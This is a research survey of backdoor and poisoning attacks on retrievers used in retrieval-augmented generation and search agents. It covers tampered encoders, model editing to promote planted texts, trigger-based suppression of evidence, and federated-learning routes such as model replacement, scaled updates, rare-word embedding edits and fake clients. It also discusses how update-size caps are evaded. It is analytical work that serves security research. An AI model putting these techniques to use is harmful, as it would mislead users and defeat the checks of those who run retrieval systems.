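BiasRAG, the 2025 attack by Bagwe and colleagues, alters the query encoder to link a social group with stereotypes and later adds documents that reinforce the link. They tested it with DPR and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and measured success as the increase, relative to an untampered system, in the share of outputs containing words from a list of stereotypes. For triggered queries about the chosen group, the increase was 90% in free text generation and 75% in question answering. For other groups, it was 7% and 13%. Queries about the chosen group without the trigger still showed increases of 22% and 15%, so the effect was not completely confined to triggered queries.

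The planted document appeared in the top five for 73.5% of triggered queries. On other queries, top-five accuracy fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and question-answering accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1%. Bagwe and colleagues report a utility loss of under 0.6%, which is hard to reconcile with either drop.

Bagwe and colleagues also ran the altered encoder with no planted documents, the condition closest to a clean index. The rate of biased wording was 61% with the trigger and 54% without it, so the encoder alone hardly behaved like a backdoor. Planted documents with an untampered encoder gave similar rates, 59% and 49%. Only the full attack, which combined the two, clearly separated triggered queries from the rest, with a gap of 68 points. Strangely, adding biased documents to the altered encoder made untriggered answers less biased. Bagwe and colleagues do not explain this, so the comparison is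 weak evidence in either direction.

*Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* (Fang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) examines backdoored retrieval in image generation. Some image generators fetch related pictures from a database and use them with the user's prompt to guide the new picture. Their retriever is a version of CLIP, a model that embeds texts and images in the same space. In the attack, called BadRDM, the attacker trains the text encoder to embed triggered prompts near a chosen set of target images, then releases the retriever and a matching database as a package. The image encoder stays fixed, so the pictures' embeddings do not change.

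To make the generator draw a certain category of object, Fang and colleagues select target images of that category from the database itself, preferring those that an image classifier identifies with the most confidence. For a specific scene, they generate suitable images and insert them into the database. The first method leaves the database unchanged and comes closer to redirection over a clean index than any of the other five studies, although the attacker supplies the whole collection.

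Fang and colleagues report strong control over the output in both versions and good results for ordinary prompts. Success here depends on what the finished picture shows, which the retrieved pictures influence but don't fully determine, because the generator also receives the prompt.

### Who controls the training data?

Attackers seldom get to choose what a victim trains on, and the amount of data changed in these experiments makes the attacks even harder to carry out. Natural Questions, one of the datasets that Long and colleagues used, has 58,900 training pairs, so poisoning 20% of it means changing almost 12,000. Li and colleagues replaced every training pair whose query contained the trigger word, which left no clean counterexamples to the association. Someone who adds a few pairs to a public dataset has far less control over the training data.

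Some evidence suggests that a small number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data implies. According to the technology news site The Stack, the Alan Turing Institute and its partners found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model does not grow with the model's size. That result concerns models that generate text, and none of the six studies here tests whether a small, fixed number of pairs would also be enough for a retriever, so the result doesn't yet answer the objection.

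Long and colleagues call poisoned data the more practical route because it needs no access to the model, and they varied the negatives because their attacker cannot know how the victim will train. This shows that the method can work without knowledge of the training procedure, but it does not explain how the attacker would get the poisoned fifth of the dataset into place. Clop and Teglia largely concede this difficulty and suggest that corpus poisoning may suffice when the topic is narrow or the attacker can accept a lower success rate.

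In the other four studies, the attacker trains the model and the victim downloads it, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the victim's data. Bagwe and colleagues note that adapting a public model costs a developer less than training one from scratch, and Li and colleagues note that developers look to public sites for the best available components. Clop and Teglia interpret even the grammatical-error attack this way, although Long and colleagues describe a victim who trains on poisoned data. Planting a backdoor through training data can therefore involve two different kinds of access, and the objection is strongest when the victim does the training.

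After publishing the model, the attacker still has to get documents into the collection it searches. Bagwe and colleagues propose first releasing a useful encoder and watching the download counts, then planting documents through web crawlers or outside data suppliers once people have adopted it. Li and colleagues argue that collections of code often come from GitHub and Stack Overflow, where anyone can post. Neither route helps against the kind of curated collection that Xu and colleagues describe.

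How hard it is to combine the two steps depends on where the documents come from. An attacker could carry out both steps against an assistant that indexes public code, but at most the first against a hospital that indexes only its own approved guidelines. In the scenarios described by Clop and Teglia and by Fang and colleagues, a single supplier provides both the documents and either the training data or the finished retriever, so the victim only has to trust one malicious source.

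### The six studies compared

Percentages in different rows are comparable only where the goal is the same.

| Study | Trigger in the query | What the attacker supplies | Target documents planted? | Success on triggered queries | Effect on ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Grammatical errors | 20% of the training pairs | Yes, 10,000 passages | A planted passage in the top five: 9–52% | Top-five accuracy changes by about one point with DPR |
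| Clop and Teglia | A topic | Training pairs and the corpus | Yes, one document | The planted document in first place: 97–100% | Same precision as after honest training, or within one point |
| Cheng and colleagues | Rare strings or everyday phrases | A finished retriever | Yes, texts written for the poisoned questions | The attacker's exact answer, with Vicuna: 61–90% | Reported as unharmed |
| Li and colleagues | A common word in programming requests | A finished retriever | Yes, ten code snippets | A planted snippet in the top five: 37–51% | Mean reciprocal rank rises from 0.614 to 0.657–0.669 |
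| Bagwe and colleagues | A trigger combined with a social group | A finished query encoder | Yes, but also tested without | Increase in stereotyped wording: 75–90%; without planted documents, 61% | Top-five accuracy falls from 90.2% to 82.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | A marker added to an image prompt | A finished retriever and the image database | Only when the goal is a specific scene | The picture shows the attacker's content: reported as highly effective | Reported as preserved |

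## What can a tampered checkpoint do without new documents?

Someone who publishes a retriever can set every weight in it, so they don't need to put anything into the victim's training data. It is less clear whether they can also do without access to the victim's documents. Three 2026 papers describe attacks on text search in which the victim installs tampered weights. In two of them, the attacker also planted documents in every reported attack. Only Xu and colleagues, in *Backdoor in the Loop*, left the corpus unchanged throughout. The other two papers show how small a change to the weights can be and how precisely it can act.

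### How a tampered model reaches its users

Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular embedding model, changes its weights and uploads the result to a public site. A developer who finds it embeds their own documents with it and runs it on their own servers, so the attacker never has to enter them. Dai and colleagues point out that the upload can pass as a useful version adapted to a language or profession. The tampered model looks like any other unless the developer accepts only signed models from publishers they know.

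Such an upload would be one of many. Besides the hundreds of bge-m3 variants, Dai and colleagues found at least 161 third-party variants of multilingual-e5-large, another widely used embedding model. Two variants of bge-m3 for Spanish law had more than 75,000 downloads each, although the name of one suggests a temporary upload. But one general-purpose variant had only 913 downloads and one compressed copy had 75, so an attacker who publishes a model can't count on anyone using it. Download counts can also exceed the number of working systems, since one developer may download the same file many times.

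A tampered model could also reach people who never chose it, because developers build new models on top of existing ones. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models on Hugging Face and found 26 original models with more than 1,000 descendants each. Of the models that others had built on, 42.8% had themselves been retrained from another model. These figures cover models for language-model applications in general, not just retrievers. They matter for retrievers only if a malicious change survives retraining, which Liu and colleagues tested.

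### Editing a few weights instead of retraining

The attackers in earlier studies trained a retriever on thousands of examples. Model editing is a quicker method that calculates a small change to a few weights, just enough to alter the model's response to chosen inputs. Researchers developed it to correct facts in language models without retraining them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how models work internally, describes the usual procedure as finding the component that produces a behaviour and then changing that component's weights. The survey also warns that as these methods become more precise, they become more useful to someone who wants to plant false information unnoticed.

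An edit to a model's weights can change how it handles one query without affecting an unrelated one. Each layer receives a list of numbers k that represents the query at that point, and computes each output as an inner product w · k, where w is a row of weights. Changing w by Δw changes the output by Δw · k. Suppose the target query reaches the layer as k = (1, 0), and the attacker needs the output to rise by 1. The change Δw = (1, 0) is enough. An unrelated query that arrives as (0, 1) gives the same output as before, because its inner product with Δw is 0.

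Now suppose the attacker adds a second target query, which reaches the layer as (0.96, 0.28), almost the same direction as the first, but for which the output has to fall by 1. Only one change satisfies both:

Δw = (1, −7)

The first query's output rises by 1, and the second's changes by 0.96 − 1.96 = −1, as required. But the edit is now about seven times as large, and it lowers the unrelated query's output by 7. Editing methods usually penalise large changes, so they would produce a compromise that achieves neither target well. Liu and colleagues define a conflict in much the same way, as two queries that produce similar inputs to the layer but require incompatible changes. The more queries an attacker lists, the more such pairs are likely to occur.

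Dai and colleagues instead train a second network to produce the edits. Training took under six minutes for one target query and more than four hours for 25, after which each edit takes less than three seconds. An attacker may not have to program the edit. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) and *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) report that current language models can change another model's weights themselves, although neither study deals with retrievers.

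### What an edit adds to planted passages

Liu and colleagues tested their attack, CAREAttack, on two popular retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and bge-m3. On the Qwen model, it altered only 1.58% of the weights. For each of three datasets, they chose 100 target questions, with five false passages per question that supported a wrong answer. The table gives the average number of those five passages that appeared in the top five results, in searches over 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. Its middle column shows the better of two versions they ran of PoisonedRAG, a well-known corpus-poisoning attack that rewrites the planted passages to rank higher and does not change the retriever.

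| Retriever | Dataset | Untampered retriever | Untampered retriever, rewritten passages | Edited retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.57 | 4.93 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | HotpotQA | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| bge-m3 | Natural Questions | 3.18 | 4.84 | 4.90 |
| bge-m3 | MS MARCO | 2.41 | 4.68 | 4.89 |
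| bge-m3 | HotpotQA | 4.87 | 5.00 | 4.99 |

The attacker planted the false passages in all of these runs. Liu and colleagues' threat model also allows for passages already in the corpus, but they report no experiment with them. This matters because the planted passages were about the target questions, so even the untampered retriever returned two to five of them. The edit only had to move the rest up a little. Sending a question to a genuine document on another subject would take a bigger change, which might also have bigger side effects.

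An attacker who can write to the corpus gains less from editing the retriever than the jump from 1.87 to 4.84 suggests. With bge-m3, rewriting the passages instead worked almost as well, and very slightly better on HotpotQA. The advantage of editing the retriever is that the planted text can read naturally. In the example Liu and colleagues print, PoisonedRAG's passages begin with nonsense strings that a filter could catch.

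The effect on answers follows the same pattern. On MS MARCO, whose passages come from web pages, the language model Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer to 3% of the target questions when the corpus was clean. Planting the passages raised this to 47%, and editing the retriever as well raised it to 93%. On HotpotQA, the rate was 94% with the planted passages alone, and editing the retriever added two percentage points.

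After the main edit, a second stage of CAREAttack adjusts the same weights to restore normal results for other questions. After both stages, the average number of correct passages in the top five for those questions had changed by about 0.02 or less. This average can hide changes, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, and it doesn't reflect any reshuffling among the remaining passages.

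The conflicts between queries were manageable. On Natural Questions with the Qwen model, a standard method that makes one edit for all 100 questions reached 4.90, while sorting the questions into groups with few conflicts reached 5.00 before the second stage and 4.93 after it. With bge-m3, the standard method disturbed other questions less than CAREAttack did. A fairly simple edit is evidently enough for 100 questions, but Liu and colleagues did not report success rates for longer lists.

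Liu and colleagues also trained the edited Qwen model further on honest data, as a developer might before using it. The count fell from 4.93 to 4.80 on Natural Questions and from 4.84 to 4.29 on MS MARCO. Across the three datasets, between 82% and 94% of the edit's effect remained. But they trained with LoRA, which adds small adjustments to chosen parts of a network and leaves the original weights fixed. They applied it to parts that the attack had not edited, so the tampered weights did not change. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the effect would survive if a developer retrained the whole model.

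### Returning a text that has nothing to do with the question

CAREAttack promotes passages that were already relevant. In DisarmRAG, Dai and colleagues set the retriever a harder task. Along with some false passages, they plant a text containing instructions for the language model. This text is unrelated to the victim's question, so an ordinary retriever would not normally return it. They first tried changing only the wording. One method got the text into the top five for only 34% of questions, and another always succeeded but produced gibberish.

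With an edited retriever, the text could stay in normal English. The text reached the top five for 96% to 100% of questions on two versions of the retriever Contriever, and for 94% to 100% on two other retrievers. These results are better evidence than CAREAttack's that changing the weights can override what a text means. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini gave only the attacker's answer to 94% of the questions when the retriever was edited, compared with 48% under the best attack that planted documents but left the retriever unchanged.

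These main results come from 100 separately tampered retrievers, each edited for one target question. A published checkpoint would be more useful to an attacker if it covered many questions. When Dai and colleagues edited one retriever to target 25 questions, the planted text still ranked first for 96% of them on Natural Questions, 86% on HotpotQA and all of them on MS MARCO.

DisarmRAG depends on planted text because it works by moving that text's embedding. If an attacker moved a genuine document's embedding instead, the document would presumably disappear from the searches where it belonged, and its usual readers might notice. DisarmRAG is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker can do with a clean index, even though it controls the ranking almost completely.

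Dai and colleagues also report that ordinary performance changed by less than 1% on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests. This is roughly true when one question is edited, but not on every test. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, three measures of ranking quality fell by 1.5 to 2 points. The losses grew with the number of target questions, and with 25 targets, scores on HotpotQA fell by 3.3 to 5.2 points. On another retriever, GTE, even a single edit lowered scores on Natural Questions by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

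The losses were this small because part of the training objective holds query embeddings in place. When Dai and colleagues removed that part, the share of relevant documents found on Natural Questions fell by 67 points, a drop developers would notice. Cheng and colleagues had reported no harm to normal queries from their own attack, TrojanRAG. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt it, ranking quality rose by seven points on the dataset used for training but fell by about four on two others. Ordinary training on a single dataset can have a similar effect, so the drop alone would not prove tampering.

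In a small experiment in the same paper, Dai and colleagues edited a reranker for 50 questions. Its average score for the question paired with the planted instruction rose from 0.000 to 0.999, while other scores changed by less than 0.005. This shows that rerankers can be edited as selectively as retrievers. The researchers left tests of a tampered reranker in a complete search system for later work.

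### An unchanged corpus and an agent that searches repeatedly

In the study by Xu and colleagues, an untampered language model acts as the search agent. It reads the user's question, writes a search query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers.

Repeated searching could help or hinder the attacker. An agent that receives useless passages can reword its query and try again, so an attack that succeeds once may still not affect the answer. But bad results can also influence the agent's next query and its decision to stop searching. The attacker controls neither, so they have to train the retriever to misbehave over a whole series of queries that the agent will write.

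Xu and colleagues used two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, with Wikipedia as the corpus. The agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B and received three passages per search. Most tests used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from HotpotQA, where answers often require facts from several documents. They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures word overlap with the correct answer.

### Suppressing evidence

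At its simplest, a tampered checkpoint can keep useful passages from the agent. Xu and colleagues trained separate retrievers for three triggers, two of them common English words. On questions without the trigger, the F1 score stayed within two points of the original retriever's, and sometimes rose. Inserting the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. With E5 on HotpotQA, for example, the score for one of the retrievers fell from 54.0 to 25.6.

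The losses were generally larger on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA. Xu and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA questions requiring evidence from several documents, so that one missing passage can spoil the answer. The agent's memory probably matters too, since a language model can answer many trivia questions without documents. Even with the backdoor active, the agent answered 41% to 46% of the TriviaQA questions exactly right. Xu and colleagues don't report how the agent performs with no documents, so it is hard to tell whether the attack just leaves the agent to rely on its memory or misleads it.

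These experiments also lack a control, because the researchers tested only the backdoored retriever, not the original one, on questions containing the trigger. The added word could lower scores even without a backdoor, and the drop of 18.8 to 30.9 points includes any such effect.

A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues avoids the problem. They collected ordinary questions that already contained a trigger word and gave them unchanged to both the original and the backdoored retriever. They mention 90 questions, and their reported percentages are consistent with 90 from each dataset. The table converts those percentages into counts of exactly correct answers.

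| Dataset | Retriever | Correct out of 90, original | Correct out of 90, backdoored | Fall in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | 39 | 11 | 34.7 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 38 | 14 | 30.9 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | 70 | 56 | 15.8 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | 69 | 58 | 13.9 |

The backdoor's trigger was a common word that the questions already contained, so nobody had to insert it. Only the retriever differed between the two runs. This is the clearest evidence so far that tampered weights alone can damage answers over a clean index. The sample is small, and questions that share a word may also share a subject, so the exact drops in accuracy are uncertain. But on HotpotQA the agent lost more than 60% of its correct answers, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

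The number of people affected would depend on the trigger word. At the 0.8% rate found in TriviaQA, the backdoor would be active for about 80 of every 10,000 questions a service received each day, and the service's overall accuracy would hardly change.

### Keeping one document in view

For the targeted attack, Xu and colleagues picked an existing Wikipedia passage about Pavia Cathedral and trained the retriever to return it for any question that contained the trigger. Although the agent kept changing its queries, the passage was among the three results in every round for 99.8% to 100% of the questions, and it came first in more than 99.7% of all rounds. The original retriever never returned it for any of these questions.

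Even without the trigger, the backdoored model still retrieved the cathedral passage for 1.8% to 2.7% of the questions. Someone who regularly read the retrieved passages might become suspicious, but someone who saw only the agent's answers probably would not.

F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, about as much as when the attacker was trying to suppress evidence, even though the target takes up only one of the three places. The trigger probably moves the query's embedding close to the cathedral passage and away from the passages that answer the question, so the target's neighbours fill the other two places. Xu and colleagues don't report what those places contained, so this explanation is only an inference.

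Some wrong answers seem to have come straight from the target. In examples from a slightly modified version of the backdoor, the agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci" both when asked for the name of the US president's helicopter and when asked about a Mexican racing driver. The cathedral passage mentions Leonardo. Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and caution that they don't establish how the agent arrived at its answers.

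An attacker would normally want the agent to give a particular wrong answer. The experiment shows that an attacker can force an existing document into the agent's search results, but it used only one document, a page about a cathedral that was unrelated to the questions. Nobody has tested whether promoting a withdrawn medical guideline in the same way would lead an agent to give the outdated advice. The guideline might well be more persuasive than the cathedral page, since the agent would have less reason to reject it.

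### Prolonging the search

The third attack is meant to waste the victim's money and time. To learn when the agent tends to stop searching, Xu and colleagues compared the passages it saw just before answering with those from earlier rounds, and trained a separate model to tell them apart. In the strongest version of the attack, they trained the retriever to return passages that this model associated with further searching for triggered queries.

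In that version, triggered questions took 78% to 88% more rounds, with the average rising from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.5 to 2.9 on TriviaQA. The agent had to process 81% to 87% more text and took 80% to 126% longer to finish. Its answers also got worse, with F1 falling by 24 to 29 points.

Part of this effect may come from bad evidence in general. In the cathedral experiment, nobody trained the retriever to prolong the search, yet the agent searched 35% to 59% longer, presumably because it had not found what it needed. The mildest version of the third attack added only 16% to 25%. The experiments had different limits on the number of rounds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Showing how much the specially chosen passages contribute would require a comparison with simple suppression under the same conditions.

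The financial damage would also be modest if the attacker waited for other people to use the trigger. Even if 3% of questions contained it, 88% more searches on those questions would raise the total number of searches by less than 3%. An attacker who could send triggered questions in bulk would do more harm, but might do about as much by sending a larger number of ordinary questions. At most six in 1,000 searches exceeded the system's text limit, although one question led to 33 rounds.

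### When the agent rewrites the question

For every search, the test system gave the retriever the user's original question joined to the agent's new query, which helped all three attacks. If the user's question contained the trigger, so did every later search, however the agent worded its own query. The near-perfect persistence of the cathedral passage depends on this repetition of the original question.

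The trigger could disappear in a system that passes on only the agent's query. An agent that splits a complicated question into simpler ones might use the trigger word in the first search but not in the second, which would then return normal results. It might also add the word when the user had not, activating the backdoor on an otherwise safe question. Xu and colleagues did not test such a system, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain.

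They also tested only one agent, built on a small model from 2024. A more capable agent might ignore an article about a cathedral when asked about helicopters and answer from its training. That would protect the answer but not the search results. It would also help least with questions that organisations most need retrieval to answer, such as those about recent events or internal documents that aren't in any language model's training data.

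The claim that normal behaviour survives has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues judged it by the agent's answers and didn't run the retrievers through standard retrieval tests like BEIR. An agent can make up for a slightly worse retriever by searching again or by remembering the answer, so its scores may not show damage that a direct test would reveal.

Finally, the only corpus in these tests was Wikipedia, which any attacker can download. All three attacks rely on knowledge of the corpus, which would be much harder to get for a company's private files.

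## How can one participant's update change a shared retriever?

Unlike the publisher of a checkpoint, a federated client can change the weights only by having its update averaged with those of other clients. Averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so even one client in a hundred can make up for its small share by sending a very large one.

### A round of federated averaging

The usual procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who designed it for mobile phones. Each round has four steps:

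1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights, w_t.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Client k subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended up with, and sends back the difference, Δ_k.
4. The server averages the differences and adds the result to w_t.

Clients with more data count for more in the average:

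w_{t+1} = w_t + Σ (e_k / e) Δ_k

Here e_k is the number of training examples client k holds, and e is the total across all clients in the round. Some servers also multiply the average by a step size, which is 1 in the formula above.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can easily produce a bad network. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points. When both models began from the same point, their average was better than either model. Federated averaging therefore gives every client the same weights at the start of a round, so a malicious client knows exactly which model it is about to change.

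The server never sees the clients' examples, so it presumably has to accept each client's own count, e_k. A client that exaggerated this count would gain influence without sending an unusual update.

### A retriever trained by five companies

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever this way in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Embedding Learning for Localized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and named the system FedE4RAG. Its five clients represent companies, including Boeing and PepsiCo, each with 8 to 13 financial documents. A language model wrote questions that passages in the documents could answer, producing 43,658 training pairs. The clients started from BGE-base, a public embedding model, and trained it for 25 rounds with the contrastive loss.

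Each company sends only its update to the shared embedding model, and later uses that model to build a private index. A malicious company would therefore change a retriever that searches collections it can't read. This makes it hard to choose an existing document as the target, unless all the companies hold some of the same public material.

Companies train the shared model on different documents, so their updates can conflict. To limit this, Mao and colleagues use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. For each training pair, the client adds to its loss the squared difference between the similarity scores from its local model and the shared model. If the shared model scores a pair at 0.70 and the local model at 0.90, the penalty is 0.04.

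FedE4RAG placed the right page among the first ten results for 79 of 100 test questions. Plain federated averaging did so for 72, no better than BGE-base without further training. The seven-question difference is small, but it suggests that distillation accounts for most of the gain.

Distillation might also help a backdoor last. A backdoored shared model gives the correct passage a low score for a triggered question. An honest client with such a question in its data would normally train the score back up, but the distillation penalty would hold it down. Mao and colleagues did not test this, because they explicitly exclude active attackers and assume that all participants follow the protocol.

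Before sending its update, each client encrypts it with homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up the encrypted updates without decrypting them. The clients then decrypt the combined result. This keeps each company's update secret from the server's operator, but it also hides malicious updates.

Federated retrievers are at an early stage. In *pFedRAG*, by He, Yuan and colleagues, clients also fine-tune an embedding model together, with some adjustment to each client's needs. But *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes combining the weights of local retrievers as a potential direction.

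### Replacing the shared model

Suppose that n clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, so that the server adds 1/n of each update. One of them is malicious and has already trained a backdoored model with weights X. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, worked out what this client must send to make the average come out at X. Setting w_{t+1} equal to X and solving for the attacker's update gives

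Δ_attacker = n (X − w_t) − (the sum of the honest updates)

The attacker doesn't know the honest updates, but late in training they tend to cancel out. The attacker can therefore ignore the last term and send n (X − w_t), the change it wants multiplied by the number of clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

When a server averages updates, one participant can outweigh the others by sending a much larger update. For example, suppose a weight in a federation of 100 clients is 0.50, and an attacker wants it to be 0.80. Ignoring the other updates, sending the difference of 0.30 moves the average by only 0.003, so the weight becomes 0.503. Sending 30 instead makes the weight 0.80. If the other 99 updates add up to 0.2, the weight becomes 0.802.

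Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on an image classifier and on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. A single malicious participant, selected for a single round, immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without harming ordinary accuracy. The backdoor then faded as honest clients kept training, but even a fairly poor backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

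Controlling the update is far more effective than only poisoning a participant's training data and sending ordinary updates. In the word-prediction task, with about 80,000 participants, model replacement needed eight malicious participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. Data poisoning needed 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants according to its results, which would be about 2,000.

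Later results on text models conflict. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, could not get model replacement to work on DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most dense retrievers). The scaled update spoiled both the backdoor and the ordinary task. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for these attacks, reports that it worked on ALBERT, another small transformer. The attackers were active for 200 rounds, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after they stopped. The attack can evidently work on transformers, but not on all of them without adjustment.

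*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic in practical systems. One obstacle is that an update many times longer than the others is easy to notice if the server can measure it.

### What a cap on update size changes

The server can limit how much any one update contributes. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule in which the server measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and scales any update longer than a fixed limit M down to length M.

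Suppose 100 equal clients take part in every round, the backdoored weights X lie at a distance of 3 from the current model, and the cap is 1. The malicious clients' updates all point in the same direction.

| | 1 malicious client in 100 | 10 malicious clients in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Length each must send to replace the model in one round, without a cap | 300 | 30 |
| Distance they move the model in one round, with the cap | 0.01 | 0.1 |
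| Rounds to reach X, if nothing undoes the change | 300 | 30 |
| Farthest they get, if honest training undoes 5% of the change each round | 0.2 | 2 |

With the cap in place, the number of attackers and their persistence matter much more. In the last row, the change stops growing once the 5% lost in each round equals what the attackers add. One attacker gets 7% of the way to X, while ten get 67% of the way. A partial change may have no visible effect, since the ranking changes only once a triggered query is more than halfway to the target. Weights and embeddings don't move in strict proportion, but 7% of the change would probably leave the results the same, while 67% might alter them.

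Sun and colleagues tested capping the length of updates on a model that reads handwritten digits, with 3,383 writers as clients and 30 of them in each round. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. With one attacker present in every round, a cap of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a cap of 5 did not stop it. The attacks also grew weaker when fewer than 1% of the clients were malicious.

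The protection 1% offers depends on the size of the federation. Sun and colleagues note that a phone network might have ten million clients, with the server picking between 100 and 1,000 per round. A given phone would then be picked at most once every 10,000 rounds, on average. At the other extreme, in a federation like FedE4RAG's, one dishonest company out of five is 20% of the membership. If all five took part in every round with equal weight, and the distance and cap stayed the same, that company would move the model by 0.2 per round. Even if honest training undid 5% of the change each round, the company would move the model 96% of the way to X in 25 rounds.

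### Words that honest clients rarely train on

The 5% in this example is arbitrary, and for some weights the true figure is close to zero. A text encoder first looks up each word or word fragment in a table that holds one row of numbers for each. Training changes a row only when its word occurs in the training data. If no honest client's data contains a word, honest updates barely change its row, and whatever an attacker writes there remains.

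Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored a federated word predictor in which the word-embedding table made up 94% of the weights. Backdoors tied to rare sentences lasted longer than those tied to common ones, probably because honest clients had sentences like the common ones in their data.

Yoo and Kwak built an attack on the same property. Their malicious client trains normally, then alters only the rows for a few rare trigger words. They tested the attack on a DistilBERT model trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. With one malicious client, the model put 87% to 98% of triggered posts in the attacker's category, and its accuracy on other posts hardly changed. On the easier task of labelling sentences as positive or negative, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time even when only 0.1% of clients were malicious.

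Altering the whole table worked less well for both the backdoor and the ordinary task, and it made the attack depend on rows that honest clients were also changing. Capping the length of each update at a level that preserved ordinary accuracy hardly reduced the final success of the rare-word attack, since changing a few rows doesn't require a long update. One capped client in 100 could move a single row by 0.5 in 50 rounds if no other client moved it back.

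The rest of the network still changes around the altered row, which can weaken the backdoor. Yoo and Kwak's attacker therefore also trains the row against shared models from earlier rounds, so that it works with more than one version of the network. This raised the attack's final success rate by up to 9.7 percentage points.

These experiments used classifiers. A retriever's backdoor must move a query to a particular part of the embedding space, which is probably harder to do by changing a single row. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that changing one word's row was enough to backdoor language models in ordinary centralised training, so the idea is at least plausible for encoders.

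A rare trigger also limits whom the attacker can reach, because few people are likely to type a word that appears in nobody's training data. The exception would be a word that becomes common after training, such as the name of a new drug or product, which an attacker with advance knowledge could plant early. This is an inference that none of these studies tested. This route is unavailable if clients train with LoRA, as many federations do with large language models, because the table then stays fixed.

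### How differences between clients provide cover

A malicious update would be easier to pick out if all clients had similar data. Suppose five clients with similar data send updates that change one weight by 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. A change of 0.50 from a sixth client would stand out. But if the five had different kinds of data and their changes were −0.40, −0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, a change of 0.50 would look ordinary.

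Participants in a federation usually hold different kinds of data, because access to unusual data is a main reason for setting one up. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should therefore accept even models that have low accuracy and differ greatly from the shared one. In a federated retriever, a hospital that specialises in dementia could have good reason to send an update that greatly changes the embeddings of questions about Alzheimer's disease. A backdoor on that topic would also change those embeddings, and attackers can train an update to resemble honest ones.

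Uneven data may make the backdoor stronger as well as harder to detect. In Yoo and Kwak's newsgroup test, the backdoor succeeded 98% of the time when topics were spread most unevenly across clients, and 87% when they were spread most evenly. They found no clear pattern on the easier task, where success was near 100% anyway.

Secure aggregation, like FedE4RAG's encryption, reveals only the combined update to the server, so the operator can't compare individual updates. This also complicates robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual updates.

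### Four routes into the shared model

A dishonest client is only one possible attacker. The table lists four attack routes and the kinds of model on which the studies discussed here tested them. None of these models was a retriever, and experiments on federated rankers and encoders are separate evidence.

| Route | Who is dishonest | How the change survives averaging | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
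| One client | A member of the federation | A scaled update, repeated updates, or weights that others leave alone | Image and text classifiers, word predictors |
| Many fake clients | An outsider who can enrol | Many updates push the same way | Classifiers |
| Honest clients with poisoned data | Someone who supplies data to the members | Many honest updates share a component | Answer-generating language models |
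| The server | The operator | The change comes after the averaging | Answer-generating language models |

An attacker can cheaply go from one malicious participant to ten by adding fake clients. Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that to take over real phones, an attacker must get past their security software or pay for devices that someone else has already infected. Fake phones need only free software, and one computer can run many of them. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) likewise rates fake clients low in both cost and required knowledge.

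In one of Cao and Gong's tests, adding 10% fake clients lowered a classifier's accuracy by 32%, even though the server discarded the most extreme values for each weight. That attack aimed to make the model worse in general, which is easier than planting a backdoor. For a backdoor, the fake clients would need a model that still handles ordinary queries well, which an attacker could probably train for retrieval from public pairs of questions and passages. Enrolling the fake clients would be harder, because a federation of five companies that know each other would notice a sixth.

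The third route needs no dishonest participant. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied ten honest clients whose training data contained poisoned examples, for instance from a public dataset. The clients trained two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, to answer questions. When poisoned examples made up 10% of the data and were spread over all the clients, the models gave the attacker's chosen output for 93% to nearly 100% of triggered questions. When they made up 2%, the rate was still above 70%.

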